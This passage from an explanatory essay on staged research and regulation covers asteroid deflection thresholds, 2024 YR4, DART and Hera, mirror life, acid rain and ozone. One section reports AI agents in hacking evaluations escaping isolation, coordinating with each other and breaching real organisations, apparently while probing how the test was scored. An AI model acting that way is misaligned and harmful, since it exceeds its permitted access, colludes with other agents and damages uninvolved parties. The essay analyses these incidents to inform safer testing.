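| International warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Preparation on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| Planning of space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Reconnaissance mission (US) | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years, with time to fly the mission |
| Prevention mission (US) | Over 10% | Depends on the expected damage | Within 50 years |

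SMPAG describes the 1 per cent threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. The 20-metre limit for preparation on the ground reflects the 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, when an object of about that size injured some 1,500 people. Planning a space mission starts at a lower probability of impact than planning an evacuation, which makes sense because spacecraft take years to build.

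The American threshold for reconnaissance is low because the mission is fairly cheap and would be useful even after a false alarm. The council estimated that a small spacecraft would cost about $70 million and its launch up to $90 million. Space agencies send similar missions to harmless asteroids for science.

Besides a 10 per cent chance of impact, prevention requires a mission that is technically feasible and much more likely to reduce the chance of impact than to increase it. The impact must also be likely either to kill around 100 or more people in the United States whom evacuation could not save, or to cost the country more than preventing it would. The council estimated that a spacecraft that rams an asteroid would cost $300–400 million, plus $150–400 million to launch, and that a nuclear mission would cost about $800 million. The Chelyabinsk asteroid, which caused about $33 million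 in damage, would not have qualified. A 50-metre asteroid over a populated part of the United States probably would, as would a 300-metre one anywhere in the world. For threats only to other countries, the council set no benchmark and recommended consulting international partners.

The remaining condition is that waiting for a more confident prediction would substantially reduce the chance of preventing an impact. If the mission would work just as well next year, the government should keep observing and decide then.

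### How much delay is too much

The council did not define "substantially", but a short calculation shows what it should depend on. Let p be the chance of impact, L the loss if the asteroid hits and c the cost of the mission. Let s₀ be the chance that a mission works if the government starts it now, and s₁ the chance if it starts later. Suppose that by then astronomers will know whether the asteroid is going to hit. The expected costs are:

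start now = c + p(1 − s₀)L

wait = p[c + (1 − s₁)L]

Starting now is therefore better if

p(s₀ − s₁)L > (1 − p)c

The left side is the extra harm that delay would let through. The right side is the money that waiting saves if the asteroid turns out to miss. For a mission that costs $800 million, this gives:

| Chance of impact | Loss if it hits | Start now if waiting cuts the chance of success by more than |
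|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 36 percentage points |
| 10% | $200 billion | 3.6 points |
| 50% | $20 billion | 4 points |
| 3% | $200 billion | 13 points |

If there is a 10 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss, waiting for certainty is justified as long as the government's chance of success falls from 90 per cent to no lower than 54 per cent. If the loss would be ten times as large, waiting is justified only if it barely reduces the chance of success.

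The last row shows a weakness in the American benchmark, which is that its fixed 10 per cent threshold ignores how much is at stake. A 3 per cent chance of losing a large city falls below the threshold, but it can justify starting a mission if the opportunity is about to close. A fixed threshold is, however, easy to agree on in advance.

### 2024 YR4 and the Earth

The thresholds had their first real test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, report that as soon as the discovery was announced, monitoring centres identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

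By the end of January 2025 the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent. That raised the asteroid to level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines an impact's probability and likely severity. No asteroid had been rated above level 2 since Apophis in 2004. On 29 January the warning network issued its first official notice of a potential impact. By then the asteroid was fading as it moved away, and only larger telescopes could follow it. Moonlight stopped observations for about a week in February. The probability peaked at about 3 per cent on 18 February, and within five days observations from some of the world's largest telescopes ruled out an impact with the Earth.

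It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise before it falls to zero. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the critical day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide. If every position is equally likely and the Earth lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to a third of its length and the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Before those observations, there was a two-in-three chance that the shorter line would miss the Earth and the risk would drop to zero. If the estimates are well calibrated, a rise is no reason to expect a further rise, and at most one in ten of the asteroids that reach 1 per cent should go on to reach 10 per cent.

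For a few weeks, the asteroid met the thresholds for an international warning and for planning space missions. It also met the American benchmark for considering reconnaissance, because nearly eight years remained before the possible impact. Its impact probability never came near the 10 per cent needed for preparation on the ground or for a prevention mission. If a government had started building a deflector when that probability peaked, it could have cancelled the work within days and lost very little. Completing the mission would have cost roughly $450–800 million at the council's prices, and it would have been unnecessary because the asteroid was going to miss.

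### 2024 YR4 and the Moon

As the risk to the Earth disappeared, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day rose, reaching about 4.3 per cent when the asteroid faded from view in May 2025. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that debris from such an impact could raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit up to 1,000 times above normal for a few days, threatening astronauts and satellites. SMPAG and the American council had written their thresholds for impacts on the Earth, so the thresholds gave no clear guidance on what to do about a lunar impact.

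The more serious problem was that waiting would bring almost no evidence. Telescopes on the ground would not see the asteroid again until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. The only earlier chance was a difficult observation that astronomers planned to attempt with Webb in February 2026. Barbee and colleagues worked out which missions could still fly:

| Mission | Launch | Main difficulty |
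|---|---|---|
| Flyby by Janus, a pair of small spacecraft in storage | June or December 2028 | Engineers designed them for larger asteroids |
| Flyby by a new spacecraft | December 2028 | About three years to build it |
| Deflection by ramming | June or July 2028 | No time to measure the asteroid's mass first |
| Deflection with a nuclear device | October to December 2028 | Such spacecraft usually take at least five years to build |
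| Break-up by ramming | April 2030 to April 2032 | Debris needs time to disperse |
| Break-up with a nuclear device | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Precise timing of the explosion at high speed |

Barbee and colleagues judged deflection impractical because the asteroid's mass was so uncertain, anywhere between about 51,000 and 711,000 tonnes. Deflection has to leave the asteroid in one piece, and their rule of thumb limits the change in speed to a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which loose material would leave its surface for good. A blow strong enough to deflect the asteroid if it was heavy might shatter it if it was light, leaving large pieces on unpredictable paths. Breaking it up completely was more promising, because a mission powerful enough for the highest likely mass would also work for any lower one. That approach did not strictly need reconnaissance first, though they strongly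 preferred it.

Two of the three possible campaigns required work to begin in late 2025, before anybody could know whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. One of them would have started building a flyby spacecraft and a ramming spacecraft at the same time, and used data from the flyby to adjust the rammer in its last year of construction. The third campaign skipped the flyby and used a nuclear device, and work on it might have been able to wait for the Webb result.

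Webb's successful observations in February 2026 ended the concern about an asteroid impact on the Moon. Barbee and colleagues had expected that even a successful detection would probably change the odds of an impact without settling whether it would happen.

Their paper gives no prices for these campaigns. At the council's general rates, the flyby and the rammer together would have cost roughly $520–960 million including launches. That may be too low, since the rammers in the study weigh between 4 and 12 tonnes, while DART, NASA's test spacecraft, weighed about half a tonne. The case for spending the full amount would have been strongest if starting in 2025 was certain to work and waiting was certain to fail. Even then, with a 4.3 per cent chance of impact, the price would have been justified only if the debris would have done at least $12–22 billion of damage. A government that started and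 then stopped in early 2026 would have lost only the first few months' spending. Barbee and colleagues suggested planning for this, with points at which to stop and other uses for the hardware.

Getting an early look at 2024 YR4 could have meant sacrificing part of another mission as well as spending money. One option was to divert OSIRIS-APEX, a working NASA spacecraft due to meet the asteroid Apophis in 2029. It could have flown past 2024 YR4 at about 10 kilometres a second, but NASA would have had to give up the long visit to Apophis and, at best, make a quick flyby of it instead.

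Waiting until June 2028 would have ruled out nearly all the chances for early reconnaissance, along with the earliest launches to break up the asteroid. A spacecraft to ram the asteroid could still have left in April 2032, but engineers would have had less than four years to build it, when the study's schedule allowed four and a half. If it failed, there would have been no later launch to fall back on. Under the American benchmark, officials would have had to judge whether this was a "substantial" reduction in the chance of success, but Webb's observations made that judgement unnecessary.

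### Testing deflection before it is needed

Some work on deflection is worth doing before astronomers find any threat. On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA wanted to find out how much a collision would change an asteroid's motion.

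The effect was easy to measure from the ground because the target, Dimorphos, is a small asteroid that orbits another, Didymos. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact and about 33 minutes less afterwards. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) gives the change in Dimorphos's speed as about 2.7 millimetres a second.

A push like this along an asteroid's path around the Sun also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the distance the asteroid drifts. A change of 2.7 millimetres a second then adds up to about 250 kilometres a year, so moving the asteroid by the Earth's radius would take about 25 years. A later push has to be much harder. Barbee and colleagues calculated that steering 2024 YR4 clear of the Moon would have required a change of at most 2.2 millimetres a second in November 2028, but up to 3.1 metres a second 50 days before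 impact, about 1,400 times as much.

DART's budget was $313 million, plus $69 million for the launch. Unlike early design work for one suspected asteroid, the test produced results that help with any asteroid a government might later decide to ram. They also provide evidence of how well ramming works, which no survey can provide.

DART answered that only in part. The change in an asteroid's speed, Δv, is

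Δv = βmv / M

where m and v are the spacecraft's mass and speed, M is the asteroid's mass, and β measures the extra push from rock thrown backwards by the collision. If no rock escapes, β is 1. If the escaping rock carries as much momentum as the spacecraft did, β is 2. Astronomers know Δv, m and v for DART, but these give only the ratio of β to M. With a 570-kilogram spacecraft travelling at 22,500 kilometres an hour, β would be about 2 if Dimorphos weighed 2.6 million tonnes and about 4 if it weighed twice that. An engineer planning to deflect a different asteroid needs to know β itself, because it determines how heavy the spacecraft has to be.

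Measuring the mass of Dimorphos is therefore one of the main tasks of Hera, a European spacecraft that launched in October 2024 and reached the two asteroids in November 2026. The European Space Agency also wants to know why the collision moved Dimorphos much more than earlier simulations had predicted. It aims to make ramming a technique that governments could rely on in an emergency.

ESA presented Hera's first findings on 25 November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), DART left a stadium-sized crater spanning the full width of Dimorphos. One side of the asteroid is flattened, and it now rotates chaotically. Hera also found hundreds of unknown boulders, several metres wide, orbiting the asteroid pair. These findings matter for deflection because a collision that reshapes its target and throws off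 large boulders is harder to predict than one that only leaves a crater.

Hera has not yet settled the value of β. *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that researchers will spend six months studying the asteroids. Hera is also carrying two small satellites. Juventas, which will study the gravity and interior of Dimorphos, is planned for release on 6 January 2027, and Milani, which will examine dust, on 30 January (*Estudiarán el asteroide cuya órbita fue desviada por la NASA*, Red Uno, 2026).

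### Where staging works and where time runs out

Asteroids suit staged commitment unusually well because observing them does not increase the danger. Gravity makes their orbits predictable, and further observations should eventually bring the estimated chance of impact to zero or 100 per cent. The council noted that the exact date of a possible impact is the first thing anyone would know for certain. A government can therefore work out how long it can safely wait before deciding.

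That date may already have passed by the time astronomers find the asteroid. By the council's figures, a reconnaissance spacecraft takes three or four years to build and between six months and two years to arrive. A rammer takes four to six years from approval to impact, judging by DART and an earlier mission that struck a comet. If the rammer waits for the reconnaissance, the two missions take about eight to twelve years, and the push then needs more years to move the asteroid far enough. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 eight years before its possible impact. With that much warning, governments have to build the rammer while reconnaissance is still under way, or skip reconnaissance.

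With a year's warning or less, a new spacecraft would not be ready in time. Such short warning is most likely for asteroids around 50 metres across, because the survey has found almost none of them, and for the long-period comets that Sagan and Ostro left out of their plan. If the impact area is small enough, evacuation is the only full measure left, so warning is useful even if it comes too late for a spacecraft.

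More telescopes would find threats earlier, and faster spacecraft would shorten the lead time a mission needs. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that the highest-priority demonstration after DART and NEO Surveyor be a rapid flyby of an asteroid 50 to 100 metres across. Barbee and colleagues cite this recommendation and argued that 2024 YR4 would make a good target for such a flyby even if it posed no danger.

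## When research or the remedy creates danger

Sagan and Ostro wanted to survey asteroids before building a machine to deflect them, partly because of cost and partly because the machine could also push an asteroid towards the Earth, which a survey cannot do. Research raises the same problem when the experiment that would measure a danger could also cause it.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro estimated odds of about 5,000 to 1 against astronomers finding a civilisation-disrupting asteroid on a collision course during the 21st century. An impact that killed 1.5 billion people once every 500,000 years would kill an average of 3,000 people a year, compared with the 3 million a year that tobacco was killing at the time.

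Misuse could happen much sooner. A country able to push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre wide that crossed the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for somebody to steer it into the Earth. The proposed survey would raise the catalogue to about 2,000, which in proportion means a suitable asteroid about every five years. The survey is harmless by itself, but it would make a deflector easier to misuse.

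Their argument comes down to a comparison. Let n be the chance per century of a civilisation-disrupting impact, u the share of that risk that would come with too little warning to build a deflector, and m the chance per century that somebody uses a deflector to cause such an impact. Building one before anybody finds a threat lowers the total risk only if

n × u > m

If n is 1 in 5,000 and u is 10 per cent, m has to be below 1 in 50,000. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact. They also doubted that safeguards would help, because countries might not share their data on orbits and nobody was likely to pay for equipment to detect nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

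Three decades of surveys have strengthened the case against building a deflector early for the largest asteroids. On average, a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth once every 700,000 years. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of these asteroids and none of those found is on course to hit, the remaining risk is about 1 in 140,000 per century. An early deflector cannot remove more risk than that, so even a very small chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit.

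### Which premises the replies attack

One objection to the estimate of m is that hardly anybody would want to use an asteroid as a weapon. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that asteroids are slow, indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once. Anyone able to redirect a large one could build simpler weapons of mass destruction for less. RAND's *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002), a study by an American research organisation, adds that threatening to drop an asteroid more than a kilometre wide would not be credible, because the effects would be too great.

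RAND also disputes how similar the two tasks are. Diverting an asteroid into the Earth when it would otherwise pass halfway between the Earth and the Moon means changing its speed by at least several tens of metres a second, even well in advance. Steering 2024 YR4 clear of the Moon four years ahead would have taken a change of about two millimetres a second. By RAND's estimate, an attacker would also need an accuracy of at least one part in 10,000 to damage a particular large target, and a 1 per cent error in the push could move the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres.

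These points are persuasive about armies, which usually want to hit a specific target, but weaker against the people Sagan and Ostro feared most, such as a dictator or a religious fanatic who wanted to kill indiscriminately. The Earth is over 12,000 kilometres wide, so someone who did not care where the asteroid landed could miss their aim point by 1,000 kilometres and still hit the planet. Founders Pledge answers that such people have easier options, including contagious biological weapons, but concedes that military bureaucracies have sometimes pursued mass destruction with little military purpose. Open Forum's *Planet wars* also recounts that in the 1960s the American writers Cole and Cox made the case for asteroid weapons, calling a captured asteroid several kilometres wide "the ideal deterrent system".

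Another reply is that even if somebody tried to steer an asteroid into the Earth, the attempt might fail. Founders Pledge points out that an attacker has to make the asteroid hit the Earth, while a defender only has to make it miss. If both have similar technology and the defender has enough warning, the defender should usually win.

The defender must first notice that the asteroid has moved. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, surveys look for new objects and do not recheck the roughly 30,000 already catalogued. RAND notes that even an advanced country has less chance of diverting a larger asteroid late. The defender must also already own a deflector, because an attacker could choose an asteroid that leaves only months to build one, whereas a natural threat may give decades. Anyone who relies on this defence therefore has a reason to build early, contrary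 to Sagan and Ostro's advice.

The last main reply is that waiting uses up lead time, so they are wrong to claim that humanity loses almost nothing by deferring the deflector. In the comparison, this would mean that u is large. The reply is strong for asteroids between 50 and 140 metres across, most of which remain undiscovered, and weak for those a kilometre across. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* also reports that, in a 2017 exercise, a typical threat might allow more than one chance to launch a deflection mission.

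The size of the asteroid also affects how dangerous a deflector is. A kilometre-wide asteroid weighs about 300 times as much as Dimorphos, if both are equally dense, so a collision like DART's would shift its path by less than a kilometre a year. Small ramming spacecraft can protect people from the asteroids most likely to surprise them without giving anyone the power to destroy civilisation. A misdirected 50-metre asteroid could still devastate a city, however. Sagan and Ostro's case for waiting is much stronger for the large nuclear systems they mainly had in mind.

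### Other ways a deflection could go wrong

A deflection mission can cause harm by accident. Nautilus describes the view that error is the real dilemma, because a push that is too weak or goes wrong might move the point of impact from one country to another. Commercial mining could make such mistakes more common, since companies may want to bring asteroids closer to cut costs. Founders Pledge also expects deliberate misuse to become more likely if people settle other planets and move asteroids routinely.

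The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* considers how planetary defense could affect the risk of nuclear war. Using nuclear explosives against an asteroid might breach treaties and weaken the taboo against their use. But a natural impact could start a war if a government mistook it for an attack. The institute lists seven past events that could have started a war this way, including a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea with the energy of 173 kilotons of TNT. Better detection reduces the risk of such a mistake because astronomers can warn the military that an asteroid is coming.

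### How much danger a study may add

If a study could itself cause the loss, the calculation of its value has to include that chance. In the base example, the loss is 1,000, a ban costs 150 and studying first costs 76. Let r be the extra probability of the loss that the research creates. Then:

cost of studying first = 76 + 1,000r

cost of banning now = 150

Studying first is better only if r is below (150 − 76)/1,000 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. In general, the extra probability must be smaller than the value of the study divided by the loss.

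| Possible loss | Study | Value of the study | Most the research may add to the probability of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 74 | 7.4 percentage points |
| 2,000 | Original | 34 | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | Original | 0 | None |
| 10,000 | Perfect | 120 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | Perfect | 120 | 0.012 points |

The costs are equal at the limit of 7.4 points, but the research is still not safe there. Adding the 4 per cent chance that the study misses a real danger would bring the total chance of the loss to 11.4 per cent, compared with zero under an immediate ban.

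The limit also depends on what would happen without the study. If a ban is politically impossible today, the alternative to the study is allowing the technology, at an expected cost of 200, and the limit rises to 12.4 points. Two people who agree about how dangerous an experiment is may therefore disagree about whether to run it, because one expects a ban without it and the other expects the technology to spread.

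### Mirror life

For the largest possible losses, hardly any added danger is acceptable. Mirror life is such a case, and scientists proposed stopping before the decisive experiment. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Researchers have made mirror-image proteins and parts of a cell's machinery, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), but nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce.

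Immune systems recognise many threats by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped from a laboratory and spread, it could infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could be sure of removing it.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror cells had been trying to make one. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant for work on mirror cells in 2019. In December 2024 recipients of that grant were among the scientists who published a warning in the journal *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had worked towards a mirror cell, now feared irreversible ecological damage and loss of life. The scientists put restriction first.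 According to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, they recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) notes that most of the people who wrote the technical report were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. They changed their minds by working through existing experiments and established biology, without making the organism. This first stage was inexpensive and added little danger compared with building a cell.

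It is uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that one would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that British government advisers thought the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but make infecting ordinary cells harder. Creating one would help to settle the question. But if the possible loss is a million units and stopping costs 150, even an experiment that gave a perfect answer would be worth running only if it added no more than about 1 in 8,000 to the probability of the loss.

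The case for stopping also depends on how much benefit would be lost, which the proposals try to keep small. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they cannot reproduce. The Straits Times article proposes continuing to allow them while limiting work aimed at mirror life and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Society would then give up only any benefits of mirror cells themselves.

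It is hard to decide where research should stop. Useful work on mirror molecules may also shorten the route to a mirror cell, so a ban on only the last step could leave little time to enforce it. The scientists estimated in 2024 that the capability was at least a decade away, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that experts expect AI to help overcome some of the remaining obstacles. Agreement among the scientists who issued the warning is valuable, but a single laboratory could ignore it. Think Global Health argues that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because once the technology exists it may be impossible to stop a determined person from using it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found near-agreement that nobody should create mirror life, but also that preventing it was proving difficult. The kz24.news article says that RAND published a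 strategy in July 2026 for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating it, and that specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem.

### AI tests that reached real organisations

Mirror-life researchers proposed stopping before an accident, but tests meant to measure the danger of AI agents have already caused some harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

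At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Both companies later paused some of their work.

Companies need to know whether an agent can break into computer systems before they give it to millions of users, so these incidents do not show that testing was a mistake. The failures also revealed weaknesses in isolation that the companies could then fix. But the companies found those weaknesses only when the isolation failed, and the organisations that were breached had not agreed to take part. A safer test would have checked the isolation first, using agents that could do little damage if they got out.

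The danger also grows with the number of tests. If each test independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing the loss, eight tests together have a 7.7 per cent chance, which is over the limit in the base example. A company that considers only the next test may find each of the eight acceptable, so it should compare the total danger of the programme with what it is likely to learn from the whole programme.

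### Safety research and faster AI

AI safety research can add danger even without an accident if it also helps companies build more capable systems. The best evidence for this worry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on the method because they wanted AI systems to follow intentions that are hard to write down. The method also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted money for building stronger ones. Making a system do what people ask makes it safer in one sense but also more useful, and it may be impossible to separate the two effects.

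The best argument on the other side is that companies would still discover profitable methods if safety researchers stopped. Companies have a strong commercial reason to find methods that make their products useful, so safety researchers may bring such a method forward by only a few months. Companies have less reason to pay for work that makes a system safer without making it sell better, and much of that work might not happen without safety researchers.

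The disagreement depends on whether a project adds more safety work than is lost by bringing dangerous AI systems closer. As a rough calculation, suppose a project does as much for safety as the whole field normally does in three months, but brings those systems one month closer. The field gains three months of work and loses one, so the project is worth doing. If it brings them four months closer, it does more harm than good. Ord's argument about nearsightedness suggests that direct work is most productive when the danger is close, so the lost month may also count for more than an ordinary one.

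Some kinds of safety research probably speed up AI more than others. A better method for making agents follow complicated instructions is likely to speed it up more than a better way to isolate them during tests. Research on measuring dangerous abilities falls somewhere in between, because a developer can use a good test of an ability as a training target. This is a reason to choose projects carefully and sometimes keep results private, but not to give up safety research as a whole.

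### Keeping research separate from the danger

Researchers can sometimes study a part of the danger that cannot cause the loss by itself. They can use mirror molecules, which cannot spread, to learn how an immune system reacts to reversed shapes. DART struck an asteroid that orbits another one, so engineers could measure the push without risking a significant change in the pair's path around the Sun. Agents can attack a simulated network with no connection to a real one. This approach works only if the danger does not depend on the part left out of the study.

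If researchers must work with the whole danger, people must be able to notice a containment failure in time and reverse it. A company can repair a breached computer system and compensate its owner, but it may be impossible to recall a bacterium that has spread through the soil. The same level of laboratory reliability may therefore be good enough for the agents but not for the bacterium.

The results must also help people prevent the harm more than they help people cause it. A catalogue of asteroids meets this condition as long as nobody can move large ones. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* describes a useful way to limit the risk. It tested whether AI models could help people recognise an unfamiliar biological threat. Twelve people with graduate training in biology predicted what mirror bacteria would do, using either a language model or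 web search alone. A technical report was about to make the danger of mirror bacteria public, so the test could measure how much the models helped without revealing a new threat.

Someone other than the researchers should judge whether an experiment meets these conditions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for controlling data that could help AI systems design dangerous pathogens, argues that researchers may not be objective enough about the risks of their own work and recommends specific rules that leave little room for local judgement. For asteroids, Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019) proposes that countries share all data on asteroid paths, give the United Nations the details of every mission, and never put an asteroid more than 20 metres wide on a path that meets the Earth. An inspector could check an orbit against that last rule before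 launch.

Some questions can't be settled by any safe experiment. Regulators then have to decide in advance what weaker evidence would be enough to lift a restriction, because it may be impossible to show that something is safe without taking the risk. For mirror bacteria, that evidence would have to come from experiments on molecules, from models and from theory. If such evidence could never be convincing enough, the pause is a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

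## Research before regulation: acid rain, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, scientists warned that pollution from power stations was making lakes acidic, that the gas in spray cans might destroy the ozone layer, and that moving genes between species might create dangerous microbes. Congress responded to the warning about lakes with ten years of research. Governments restricted the spray-can gases in stages, starting before anyone had measured any damage, and biologists halted some of their own experiments. Acid rain and ozone loss turned out to be real dangers, but the feared microbes never appeared.

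The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* compares histories of this kind using the same questions, such as when the first credible warning came and what regulators did about it. Judging a staged plan also requires asking what people learned, whether it changed policy and what losses the delay caused.

### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel turn into acids in the air and fall with the rain. It was already known that making lakes less acidic would require cutting sulphur emissions, according to *Lessons Learned from Acid Deposition*. Nobody had settled how large the cuts should be, what they would cost or how to regulate emissions. The politics were difficult because the damage often appeared far from the power stations that caused it.

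According to the National Academies, President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year research programme on acid rain in August 1979, and Congress authorised it in June 1980. It became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), and The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* puts its cost at half a billion dollars. For most of the decade, the Reagan administration resisted new controls and asked for more research. Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 before NAPAP had issued its final assessment. The law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits to emit it. The first cuts were due in 1995, 15 years after the study began.

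Critics charge that the research served as a reason for delay, and the timing supports them. Around the time the programme began, the American and Canadian governments jointly called acid rain an "already serious problem" and said that the best protection was to reduce pollution. Congress legislated in 1990 without the final assessment, so it did not need the assessment to act. When the assessment appeared, *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* credited NAPAP with significant science but found key gaps in its work on the benefits and costs that mattered most to policy. The main bill in 1990 came from a new president, George H. W. Bush, so the change of administration may have contributed more to the cuts than any research result.

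In the research programme's defence, NAPAP (2010) wrote that the research of the 1980s "culminated in" the 1990 controls. But NAPAP has an interest in claiming credit, and a law passed at the end of a research programme is not necessarily a result of it. A stronger defence is that Congress might have done nothing more even without the programme, because regions that burned a lot of coal would still have objected to paying for cleaner lakes elsewhere.

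Some people who knew the research well were also not persuaded by it. The bills before Congress in 1990 would cut sulphur dioxide from coal plants by about half. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had directed NAPAP's research, wrote that year that they were a "crash effort" costing tens of billions of dollars. Congress had never said what finding would lead to cuts, so ten years of results could not settle whether it was time to make them.

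The research was cheap compared with the controls. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Our impact* (2010), from a campaign group that favoured the controls, quotes an industry forecast that the 1990 law would cost electricity companies up to $4.5 billion a year. At that rate, NAPAP cost about as much as six weeks of compliance. The delay did more harm by allowing ten more years of pollution, which NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* later linked to damage to public health, lakes and forests. Congress could have ordered a modest cut in 1980 without waiting for the research, then used the results to decide how much further to go. It did something similar after 1990, when it kept NAPAP running and, according to NAPAP, asked it to assess the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls.

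### The ozone layer: cheap restrictions and a falling estimate

The warning about ozone rested on less evidence. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages living cells. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. This was a prediction from chemistry, and *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) reports that even in 1987, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. Benedick was the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, so he knew the record well but also had his reputation at stake.

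People took the inexpensive steps early. Consumers boycotted aerosol sprays and some firms switched to other propellants, so CFC production had fallen sharply by 1976. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" anticipate would harm the stratosphere and endanger health, a standard well short of proof. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, as Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) describes, but most other uses continued.

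Meanwhile, expert panels of the US National Academy of Sciences kept revising their estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose. The first two figures below come from Jacobs (1980), *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the others come from a New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) timeline.

| Year of report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
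| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that some members of Congress seized on the 1982 report to argue against regulating CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to do research and exchange information, but they could not agree on controls.

Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Benedick explains that chlorine had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and that the collapse began only above that level. The years without damage were therefore weak evidence of what would happen next.

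### How evidence can mislead

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008), in the supplement to *Negative Learning*, use the falling estimates as an example of negative learning, in which new information moves scientific belief away from the answer that later proves right. Models in the early 1980s generally left out the reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that destroy ozone over Antarctica, so the predictions were still wrong after better measurements of the included reactions had refined them.

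They also simulated the problem for climate change. An imaginary observer estimates how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and updates the estimate by Bayes's rule every ten years. The observer's model omits a feedback that adds to the warming once the temperature has risen by a degree. In three of the four cases they tried, the observer's estimate narrowed to a range above the true value, even though the observer applied the rule correctly.

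The same thing can happen in the base example, where the prior probability of danger is 20 per cent and the study should catch 80 per cent of dangers. Suppose the study leaves out the process that makes the technology dangerous, so it raises an alarm 10 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real. After a clean result, the legislature believes that the probability of danger has fallen to 5.3 per cent, although the result means nothing. Using the earlier formula, the expected cost of following the study is

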